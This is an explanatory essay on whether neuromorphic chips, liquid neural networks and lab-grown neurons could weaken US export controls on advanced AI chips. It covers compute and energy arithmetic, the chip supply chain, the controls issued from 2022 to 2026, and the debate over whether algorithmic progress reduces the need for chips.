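# Neuromorphic chips, liquid neural networks and living neurons as challenges to the advanced-chip advantage in AI

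## How AI came to depend on advanced chips, and what export controls assume

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models on advanced chips. These are data-centre processors, such as those from the American company Nvidia, that are made with a leading manufacturing process and work with fast memory. Few companies can design such chips, and fewer can make them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale, especially to China, to slow its rivals' progress in AI. That policy depends on rivals having no other good way to do the same work. Research on neuromorphic chips, liquid neural networks and biological computing might eventually provide one.

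A neuromorphic chip imitates neurons by keeping memory beside its processing units and computing mainly when signals arrive. Most such chips run spiking neural networks, whose units send one another brief pulses, called spikes, instead of continuous values.

A liquid neural network is software. It is a small recurrent network, meaning it carries an internal state forward from moment to moment, and its units follow differential equations whose time constants change with the input. Its developers have aimed it largely at edge devices, such as drones and sensors, that run AI on board instead of in a data centre.

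Biological computing uses living cells to process information. Here the cells are neurons that researchers grow on electrodes in a dish. The electrodes stimulate the neurons and record how they fire, and an ordinary computer turns those recordings into an output.

### What a large model computes

Nearly all current AI models are artificial neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters from data, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

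The recipe is mostly matrix multiplication. A layer of the network takes in a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and puts out a list of m numbers, each of them a weighted sum of all the inputs:

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

The weights w are parameters, and they form a matrix, a table with m rows and n columns. Computing the layer takes m × n multiplications and about as many additions. Between layers, the network applies simple steps that need little computation by comparison.

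Each of these multiplications and additions is a floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Engineers count compute, the amount of calculation available or used, in FLOP. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it uses each parameter about once per token. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP to process one token. Training costs more, because after each forward pass the computer works backwards through the network to find out how every parameter should change, and the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. That gives about 6N FLOP per token of training text. (Many recent models switch on only part of their parameters for any one token, and for them N is the part in use.)

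Training a model of 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the run would take about 2,850 years on one H100 and three and a half months on ten thousand.

Runs of this size are recent. Training compute for frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, has doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, according to figures from earlier work collected in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The example above is more than three times that threshold.

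### The cost of moving data

The arithmetic is often less demanding than fetching the parameters. The processor has to retrieve them from memory before it can multiply anything, which takes time and energy.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. Generating one token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can do in 0.14 milliseconds. But the chip also has to read all 70 gigabytes. That takes 0.7 seconds from a desktop computer's ordinary memory, at perhaps 100 gigabytes per second, and the processor is idle for nearly all of that time. Reading a number from a separate memory chip can also use a hundred or more times as much energy as multiplying it. Engineers call this bottleneck the memory wall.

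Graphics processing units (GPUs) do the arithmetic for AI. Engineers first built them to draw images, which also takes a huge number of small, identical sums, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work side by side. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) trace the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training.

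High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the fetching. Manufacturers stack memory chips, run thousands of connections through the stack and place it millimetres from the processor. A recent data-centre chip can read 5,000 gigabytes per second from its HBM, so the 70 gigabytes arrive in 14 milliseconds, fifty times faster than on the desktop machine. That is still a hundred times longer than the arithmetic takes. Operators make up much of the difference by serving many users at once, so the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to every waiting request.

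In-memory computing addresses the same problem more directly by doing arithmetic inside or right beside the memory that holds the data. Neuromorphic chips use part of this approach, which accounts for much of the interest in them as AI hardware.

### A narrow supply chain

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres. The names stopped matching any physical measurement long ago, but a smaller number still means a denser chip, with more arithmetic units in the same area and less energy per operation. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), US rules count a logic chip as "advanced-node" if it is made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less, or if it uses nonplanar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it.

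Very few firms work at the leading edge of the chip industry. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD design AI chips but own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Japan's Tokyo Electron is a major supplier of other essential tools. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

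Sastry and colleagues call this chain "highly inelastic", meaning that supply cannot quickly rise to meet demand. A newcomer with an excellent chip design would still need a foundry, and a new foundry would still need ASML's machines. The countries just named are all either the United States or its partners, and US policy exploits that fact.

### US controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules for the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain items for making chips (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). BIS later said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

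The 2022 rule judged a chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower links for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS replaced that criterion with performance density, roughly a chip's processing performance per unit of area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers passing chips on to China, and added more manufacturing equipment to the controls.

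A third round followed on 2 December 2024. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, it mainly targeted China's effort to build an independent chip industry, and it came with more than 140 additions to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters generally need a licence to sell. It also extended the controls to HBM. Earlier hardware rules had focused on processors and did not cover memory, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

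The same package, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended the foreign direct product rule, which is important for any new kind of hardware. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over goods that a foreign company makes abroad, even with no American parts, if the company used American technology, software or equipment to make them. The 2024 additions cover certain chipmaking tools from any country if they contain even one American chip.

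In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers and controlled the parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it only on 19 November 2026, though many accounts treat the May announcement as the repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how, in the meantime, nobody could be sure which parts still applied.

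Policy towards China loosened for a while. Before January 2026 BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips there under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Eligible chips must fall under ceilings on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), the score US rules use to decide whether a chip needs an export licence. Among other conditions, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. By December 2026, however, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

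Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips from data centres in Southeast Asia, which could legally buy Nvidia's best, according to the consultant Paul Triolo in Pak's report, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it gives companies headquartered in China, or with a parent there, more than 12 million TPP of computing. The rule treats other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. VOA puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The limit equals about 760 of the older H100s, which score a little under 16,000 TPP each, and those would need nearly four years for the training run worked out above. So the rule leaves room for renting chips to run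 models but very little for training a frontier model.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

Congress may soon tighten export controls further with three chip bills that are not yet law. Eastland reports that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a tracking mechanism in exported advanced chips, and the Match Act would tighten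 limits on chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron.

### Four premises

The controls came before any full theory of them. Sastry and colleagues supplied that theory in February 2024. Their interest was wider than export policy, since they wanted to know whether governments could use compute to oversee AI in general, and they disagreed among themselves about which uses would be desirable. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, they argue, whereas chips are physical objects from a concentrated industry. From their account, and from the way the rules work, one can draw four premises on which the controls rest:

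1. Frontier AI needs very large compute.
2. Only advanced chips can supply it.
3. A few allied states can close off those chips.
4. Compute can be measured and detected.

Premise 1 is the best established. Sastry and colleagues point to research showing that the general performance of large models improves predictably with more compute. But they also note that specialised systems have done impressive things in some domains with far less compute, and that controls on compute would probably miss dangers such as specialised military AI. A small liquid network that flies a drone, for example, could matter a great deal in a war without weakening the premise about frontier models.

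Premise 2 gets less defence than the others, perhaps because it seemed obvious in 2024. Sastry and colleagues base their case on "AI chips", by which they mean high-end data-centre chips. They list hardware progress among the things that could undermine compute governance, and they advise governments to review periodically which technologies they control. The premise is already too strong if read strictly, since a buyer can gather many weaker chips and pay more for electricity and engineering. The defensible version is that only advanced chips supply frontier-scale compute at a bearable cost. Neuromorphic chips and living neurons bear on this premise most directly, and to overturn it they would have to supply that compute for less.

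The evidence for Premise 3 is the supply chain and the fact that a seller can withhold a physical chip, while nobody can withhold a published algorithm. The rental trade exposed a weakness, because a company barred from owning a chip can still rent one. The premise also has a time limit. Ansari, a computer engineer who restated the case for compute governance in April 2026, warns that governments have a shrinking period in which chip manufacturing is concentrated enough for them to build controls into the hardware. The premise applies to a new kind of hardware only if that hardware needs the same foundries and tools.

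Ansari repeats the claim behind Premise 4, that compute is detectable and quantifiable, but shows that much of this has yet to be achieved in practice. Export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a shipment is diverted through a third country, and stop a restricted company from assembling equal computing power from the cloud or lesser chips. Ansari judges that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' self-reported figures.

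Software that monitors power draw and network traffic has identified AI training among other work with 95 per cent accuracy, though in data centres where nobody was trying to hide it. Electricity use alone can reveal a large cluster but cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Meters inside the chip that count FLOP would be more informative, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

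All of this assumes that the machine performs floating-point operations. Much neuromorphic hardware works by passing spikes, and a dish of neurons does no floating-point arithmetic, so a regulator would need another unit to measure either one.

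## The case that new kinds of hardware could get round the controls

The US controls block one route to advanced chips, which is to move from each process node to the next using ASML's lithography machines. Some analysts expect China to look for another. Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reasons as a Chinese planner might in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. He argues that China will probably "invest in areas where U.S. export controls are weaker or nonexistent". His first example is neuromorphic computing, which might use far less energy than conventional processors. He also names graphene and other ultra-thin materials, which could replace silicon.

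Harithas points out that China has skipped stages of technology before. It came to lead the world in electric cars without mastering the combustion engine, and Huawei grew into a telecommunications giant through internet telephony instead of the telephone switches that Lucent and Nortel sold. He also recalls that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s, when optical lithography seemed close to its limits. Optical lithography then kept improving for decades. Harithas takes this as evidence that experts often misjudge where chipmaking is heading, but it is also an example of an established technology beating a more exotic alternative.

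Harithas sees some value in the controls. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, or specialised AI processors, against 4.6 million in China. China could still gather enough of them in one place to match the largest American training runs for a while. But if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, and a mix of smuggled, downgraded and home-made chips will not suffice. Scale then "is the game itself", Harithas writes. New hardware matters in his account because it might let China compete on something other than scale, though he grants that China may bet on the wrong technology.

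Some Chinese economists describe getting round the controls with new kinds of hardware as a way "to change lanes and overtake". Matthew Reynolds reports in CSIS's *Controlling Light* that Chen Wenling, of a government-backed think tank in Beijing, applied the phrase to photonic chips, which use light to carry or process data. Factories can make these chips on older machinery that China already has. Beijing has funded alternative chip materials and designs since the late 2010s, partly to get round export restrictions, according to MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported that a chip made with a decades-old 180-nanometre process ran certain vision tasks 3,000 times faster than a leading GPU. Reynolds cautions that such chips do only a narrow range of tasks, that optical computing may be years or decades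 away, and that American and allied firms are working on it too. The same doubts apply to neuromorphic chips.

Rakesh Kumar, a chip engineer at the University of Illinois, puts less weight on new hardware. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), he argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, and that China can offset the extra cost with clever software, ample electricity and good links between weaker chips. Many uses, such as facial recognition and logistics, need only simple models. He also saw signs that the benefits of the largest models were levelling off, but models have improved rapidly in the year since, which weakens that part of his case. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise relies on better algorithms, smuggling and the spread of smaller models, and neither argument depends on neuromorphic chips.

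### The hardware lottery

Harithas's boldest claim is that today's huge compute requirements "are not inevitable". He attributes them to how transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, came to exploit the GPUs that were available.

Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent. To read the thousandth token of a text, the computer needed the model's internal state after the 999th, so it had to work through the text in order, which left much of a GPU's capacity for parallel arithmetic unused. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, that makes about half a million comparisons, but in training the GPU can do nearly all of them in parallel, as matrix multiplication. The transformer therefore uses a lot of compute, but in a form that GPUs supply efficiently.

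In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic ideas by the 1980s, but the networks performed poorly on the computers of the time, and most of the field moved on. Neural networks succeeded only after researchers began to train them on GPUs. In 2012 a Google team needed 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team matched it using a few machines with GPUs.

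Hooker also describes a more recent example, capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run badly on GPUs, so researchers have found it hard to test them at scale, and nobody can say whether the idea is weak or was only held back by the hardware. She warns that such cases will become more common as chips become more specialised. According to SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, today's chips are extremely good at matrix multiplication and the few steps that go with it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that the industry will keep refining transformers and neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then improves it repeatedly.

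Spiking and liquid networks are both recurrent, so both are poorly suited to GPUs. A spiking network should save energy because most of its units are silent at any moment, but a GPU usually computes every unit at every time step, including the silent ones. A poor result for such a network on a GPU is therefore weak evidence against it.

That gives researchers a reason to look again at abandoned methods, but it is not evidence that any particular one will succeed. Supporters of any failed idea could blame bad luck with hardware, but most failed ideas probably failed on their merits. Hooker lists neuromorphic and biological hardware among the bets that deserve more funding, but she puts the lead time for new materials at 10 to 20 years.

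The controls might change which methods the hardware lottery favours. A laboratory that cannot buy the best GPUs has less reason to confine itself to methods that suit them. But Huawei's AI chips are also built for matrix multiplication, so Chinese laboratories still have good reason to stay with transformers. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained a brain-inspired language model called SpikingBrain on Chinese-made GPUs. The director of the institute that built it said that it "opens up a non-Transformer technical path" (CGTN, 2025).

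### What the brain does on 20 watts

The best-known argument for brain-like hardware is that the brain runs on about 20 watts, which Hooker compares to the power of an electric shaver, while one H100 can draw 700. The argument holds that if evolution built a general intelligence on so little power, current AI must need so much because it is built the wrong way. Some advocates say the brain is thousands of times more efficient. Slides for an August 2026 talk, *类脑计算* (2026) ("Brain-inspired computing"), give the brain's efficiency as about 10,000 trillion operations per second per watt, against 1.5 trillion for Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100.

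Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, favours brain-inspired engineering, so he had no motive to play down the brain's lead. In *More than MACs* (2025), he points out that power alone is a poor measure, because a chip may also get much more done each second. He therefore compared the energy that the brain and a chip use for the same piece of work.

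People speak at about 200 words per minute. A brain running on 20 watts uses 1,200 joules in that minute, or about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with published energy measurements for 12 language models on H100-class chips, allowing two tokens per word, and found that the models used distinctly less energy per word. The comparison is rough because a speaker's brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy for all of that because a brain cannot switch those functions off.

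His other estimate starts from synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion of them, and its neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average, which makes 70 trillion to 700 trillion synaptic operations a second. Dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 3.5 trillion to 35 trillion operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he used fall below that range, but some that work with low-precision numbers reach it. He expects the gap might close within a decade.

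On these figures the brain beats the A100 by a factor of between 2 and 23, far from the thousands in the slides. Reaching 10,000 trillion would require counting each synaptic event as hundreds of operations. That might be defensible, since a synapse does more than multiply two numbers, and Olin-Ammentorp himself calls equating the two reductive. But the larger figure then depends on how one defines an operation.

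### Why the comparison changes outside the data centre

The GPU's low energy use per word depends on serving many people at once, because of the memory wall. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, the chip needs 14 milliseconds to read all the parameters from HBM, and at 700 watts it uses about 10 joules in that time. If it is serving one person, those 10 joules produce one token, so a word takes 20 joules, over three times the brain's 6. If it is serving 50 people, the same reading takes about 0.4 joules per word.

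Engineers call this batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token, for a batch of b requests, as

E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

where k is the cost of loading the parameters and m is the extra cost of each request. With a large batch, k almost disappears. With a batch of one, the user pays all of it, and larger batches also make each user wait longer.

A brain avoids this problem because its synapses both store the parameters and apply them. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that these synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at about 4.7 bits each, whereas the largest of the 170 AI systems holds 0.288 terabytes. Even a chip designed to keep parameters beside its arithmetic units often cannot hold all of a large model's parameters and must fetch the rest from outside the chip.

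The brain's advantage in running a trained model is greatest in a robot, drone or other machine that serves one user and must respond immediately. It mostly disappears in a data centre with many users. This weakens the case that neuromorphic chips could get round the export controls, which mainly target data centres.

For learning, however, Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's 100 watts, since a person gathers experience with all of it, and finds that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. At that rate, the body uses about 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years. The previous section's example run, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 17,500 megawatt-hours for the chips alone, roughly what 800 people use by the age of 25.

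The difference comes largely from how much each system changes when it learns. Training a large language model runs all the text through the network and adjusts every parameter again and again. A brain learns while it works, on timescales ranging from seconds for some memories to months for skills, and changes mainly the regions that an experience involves. Olin-Ammentorp notes that nobody has found a method that updates a large language model so selectively and still works well.

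The size of this gap suggests that present training methods are far from any physical limit, even if people and AI models are not learning the same thing. No person absorbs most of the written record, and a newborn brain already carries the results of evolution. Developers can also copy a trained model to any number of machines, whereas each person has to learn from the beginning. This apparent room for improvement is still the best support the brain offers for the case against the controls, since demand for compute is most concentrated in training.

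Olin-Ammentorp concludes that engineers should stop trying to beat GPUs at efficient multiplication, which the industry is already improving fast. He thinks they should instead pursue dense, inexpensive memory combined with processing, and hardware that learns on the spot. Memory cells that store a value as electrical resistance have shown high capacity, endurance and stability in separate experiments, but combining these in one commercial product "continues to prove challenging". He also considers demonstrations on MNIST, a 30-year-old set of handwritten digits, insufficient evidence that a technique can scale.

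### Which premises are in dispute

Harithas disputes two of the four premises behind the controls. His claim about transformers challenges Premise 1, that frontier AI needs very large compute. He accepts this premise for current models, as do defenders of the controls such as Feith, who holds that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale", but he denies that it has to stay true. His expectation about neuromorphic chips challenges Premise 2, that only advanced chips can supply the compute. Neither claim challenges Premise 3, because the allies could still withhold advanced chips even if China no longer needed them. Premise 4, that compute can be measured, would be weakened only as a side effect.

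For Harithas to be right about Premise 1, someone would have to find a method that reaches frontier performance with much less training compute. Small models have caught up with older large ones. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. But developers can apply the same improvements to large models. If a new method ran well on GPUs, American laboratories could adopt it as soon as it became public, and they would have three times as many chips to run it on. A new method would weaken the controls only if extra compute stopped adding much capability, or if the method ran badly on GPUs and well on hardware China could make.

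The second possibility involves Premise 2. A new machine would have to train large models as well as run them, at a cost per unit of useful work that competes with GPUs in a busy data centre. China would have to manufacture it in quantity without the foundries, tools and memory that the controls already cover. China would also need to stay some years ahead of American and allied companies building the same thing. If new materials take 10 to 20 years, as Hooker estimates, those companies would have plenty of time to notice.

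## The case that advanced chips will stay decisive

Defenders of the chip controls can agree with Harithas that something better than the GPU may be possible and still expect frontier AI to stay on advanced chips. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, co-wrote the compute-governance paper with Sastry. He explained why around the start of 2025 in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, saying export controls would still matter as long as training and deploying models depended on compute. He said new designs that needed little compute would be "a bigger challenge" and could make the controls ineffective, but he thought a great deal would have to change first.

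### What a rival has to beat

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, the software programmers use to control its GPUs. Researchers have built most of their AI tools on it, so they can usually test a new idea on a GPU straight away. A neuromorphic chip needs its own software and often a different kind of network.

Investment favours advanced chips just as heavily. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the combined data-centre spending of the five largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025. They cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80 per cent of the revenue from AI accelerators. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and several start-ups make chips only for transformers, but these are also advanced chips. Amazon's Trainium3, for instance, uses a 3-nanometre process. AI could therefore remain just as dependent on the same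 few factories even if Nvidia lost much of its market.

ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, compares this with an argument among processor designers in the 1980s and 1990s over whether to replace Intel's x86 design with simpler ones. Pat Gelsinger of Intel replied that software did not need to be very efficient, because the hardware would keep improving. A new kind of AI chip faces the same difficulty, since it has to beat the GPUs on sale when it is finished, and Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year.

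### Good ideas end up in ordinary chips

GPU makers can also copy much of what makes brain-like hardware attractive. A spike carries very little information, so it takes little work to process. GPUs now do something similar by using shorter numbers. Developers used to store each parameter in 16 bits, but Patel and Singh describe a method called GPTQ that cuts this to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section fills 70 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter and 35 at four, so a chip with HBM can read the four-bit version in 7 milliseconds instead of 14. Recent GPUs also do arithmetic directly on 8-bit floating-point numbers.

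Sparsity, which means skipping calculations that involve zeros, is harder for GPUs to copy. Engineers can set two of every four parameters to zero, and because the zeros follow a regular pattern, a GPU can skip them and do half the work. GPUs are much worse at exploiting zeros that appear in unpredictable places and change with the input. Spiking networks produce that kind of sparsity, so neuromorphic chips might keep this advantage.

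Memory is a mixed case. When a transformer writes text, it stores numbers for all the earlier tokens in a key-value cache and rereads the whole cache for each new token. Designers have changed the transformer to shrink this cache. Meta's Llama 3 models share parts of it, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek compressed it to about a tenth of its original size. Patel and Singh call this a "hardware-driven trajectory". It is an example of the hardware lottery, because researchers keep adjusting the winning design to suit the chips they have.

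Even so, the cache remains a problem. Patel and Singh calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needs a 43-gigabyte cache for 128,000 tokens of earlier text. Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the energy needed per user to read it. Reading 43 gigabytes from HBM takes almost 9 milliseconds, which at 700 watts uses about 6 joules per token. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so each word takes roughly 8 joules, or 12 with the two tokens per word that Olin-Ammentorp allows. Both figures are above the 6 joules per word that he gives for the brain. The GPU's advantage in the data centre is therefore much weaker for long documents than for short conversations.

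Patel and Singh think processing inside or near memory is the most promising near-term answer, but they expect it to work alongside GPUs in the same systems, not replace them. If they are right, the companies that already sell AI hardware will adopt this approach too.

### Access and lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more organisations can afford to reach any given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets more from the compute they already have, so the largest investors can reach new capabilities first.

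Suppose a leader can spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run and a follower only 10²⁵, and better methods, available to both, triple training efficiency each year. Three estimates quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) put the real rate at roughly three to four times a year. The table below shows how their positions change if neither buys more chips. The last two columns convert each budget to the FLOP it would be worth at today's efficiency.

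| Years from now | FLOP needed to match today's best model | Follower's budget is worth | Leader's budget is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |

The follower matches today's best model after about 25 months, but by then the leader has ten times its current effective compute. The ratio between them never changes, although faster progress shortens the delay. If the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the follower is ln R / ln g years behind. With fourfold growth each year, the delay falls from 25 months to 20.

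Access matters more than the lead if a government fears a fixed ability, such as breaking into a poorly defended network, and export controls can then only buy time. Heim accepts this, saying that "any given capability becomes easier to access over time". The lead matters more if the government fears that a rival will win a contest in which each side's AI works against the other's. Heim adds that a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI agents.

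The example assumes that both sides learn of each improvement at the same time. A follower that found a tenfold improvement and kept it secret would catch up. But leading American laboratories have largely stopped publishing their designs, which widens their lead. Heim warns that theft could erase that lead. Someone who stole a finished model would not need to train one.

Some improvements also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a very large one. If a method quadrupled the leader's efficiency but only doubled the follower's, the leader's tenfold advantage would become twentyfold.

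The most important assumption for new hardware is that the improvement runs on chips the leader already owns. If a training method worked only on neuromorphic chips, whoever could build the most of those chips would have the advantage, and the leader's GPUs would not help.

### How much recent progress came from chips

The two sides also disagree about how much AI progress needs more chips. OpenAI published unusually detailed evidence in November 2026. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better.

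In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave losses, measured on the company's own computer code, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models have fallen below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that model, the probability assigned to the right answer for a typical token rose from about 37 per cent to 47 per cent.

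METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A shortage of chips was part of the reason. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier trend. That would have occupied at least 200,000 GPUs for months, at a time when OpenAI had perhaps 500,000 and needed many to serve its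 users. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve a model after pretraining.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of saved-up research and spare compute at once. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76, spread evenly from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, is about 0.04 a year, less than twice METR's earlier rate. It isn't possible to determine from the record how much each cause contributed, because OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each model.

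The loss also misses much of a model's capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by reporting his own company's losses and warning that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

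This progress after pretraining still used chips, because reinforcement learning needs compute, and so does writing out long reasoning before answering. Heim gives the example of a model that takes ten seconds to answer a question instead of one, and uses its GPUs throughout. He therefore thought the move towards reasoning models left the case for the controls intact.

Anthropic's figures are better evidence that algorithms matter. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms, not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). The largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as a commenter points out in backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

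A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months. Those chips are well under 1 per cent of the 4.6 million accelerators, of mixed quality, that Harithas projected China would have by the end of 2025. So the final training run for a strong model does not put the frontier out of reach. The experiments before it and the service to users after it need more compute. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research. Heim argues that efficiency breakthroughs often come from large-scale experiments, so a chip shortage slows the discovery of better algorithms.

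AI is beginning to make this link stronger. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that its models' capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI agents find the better algorithms, a company with more chips can run more agents to look for them.

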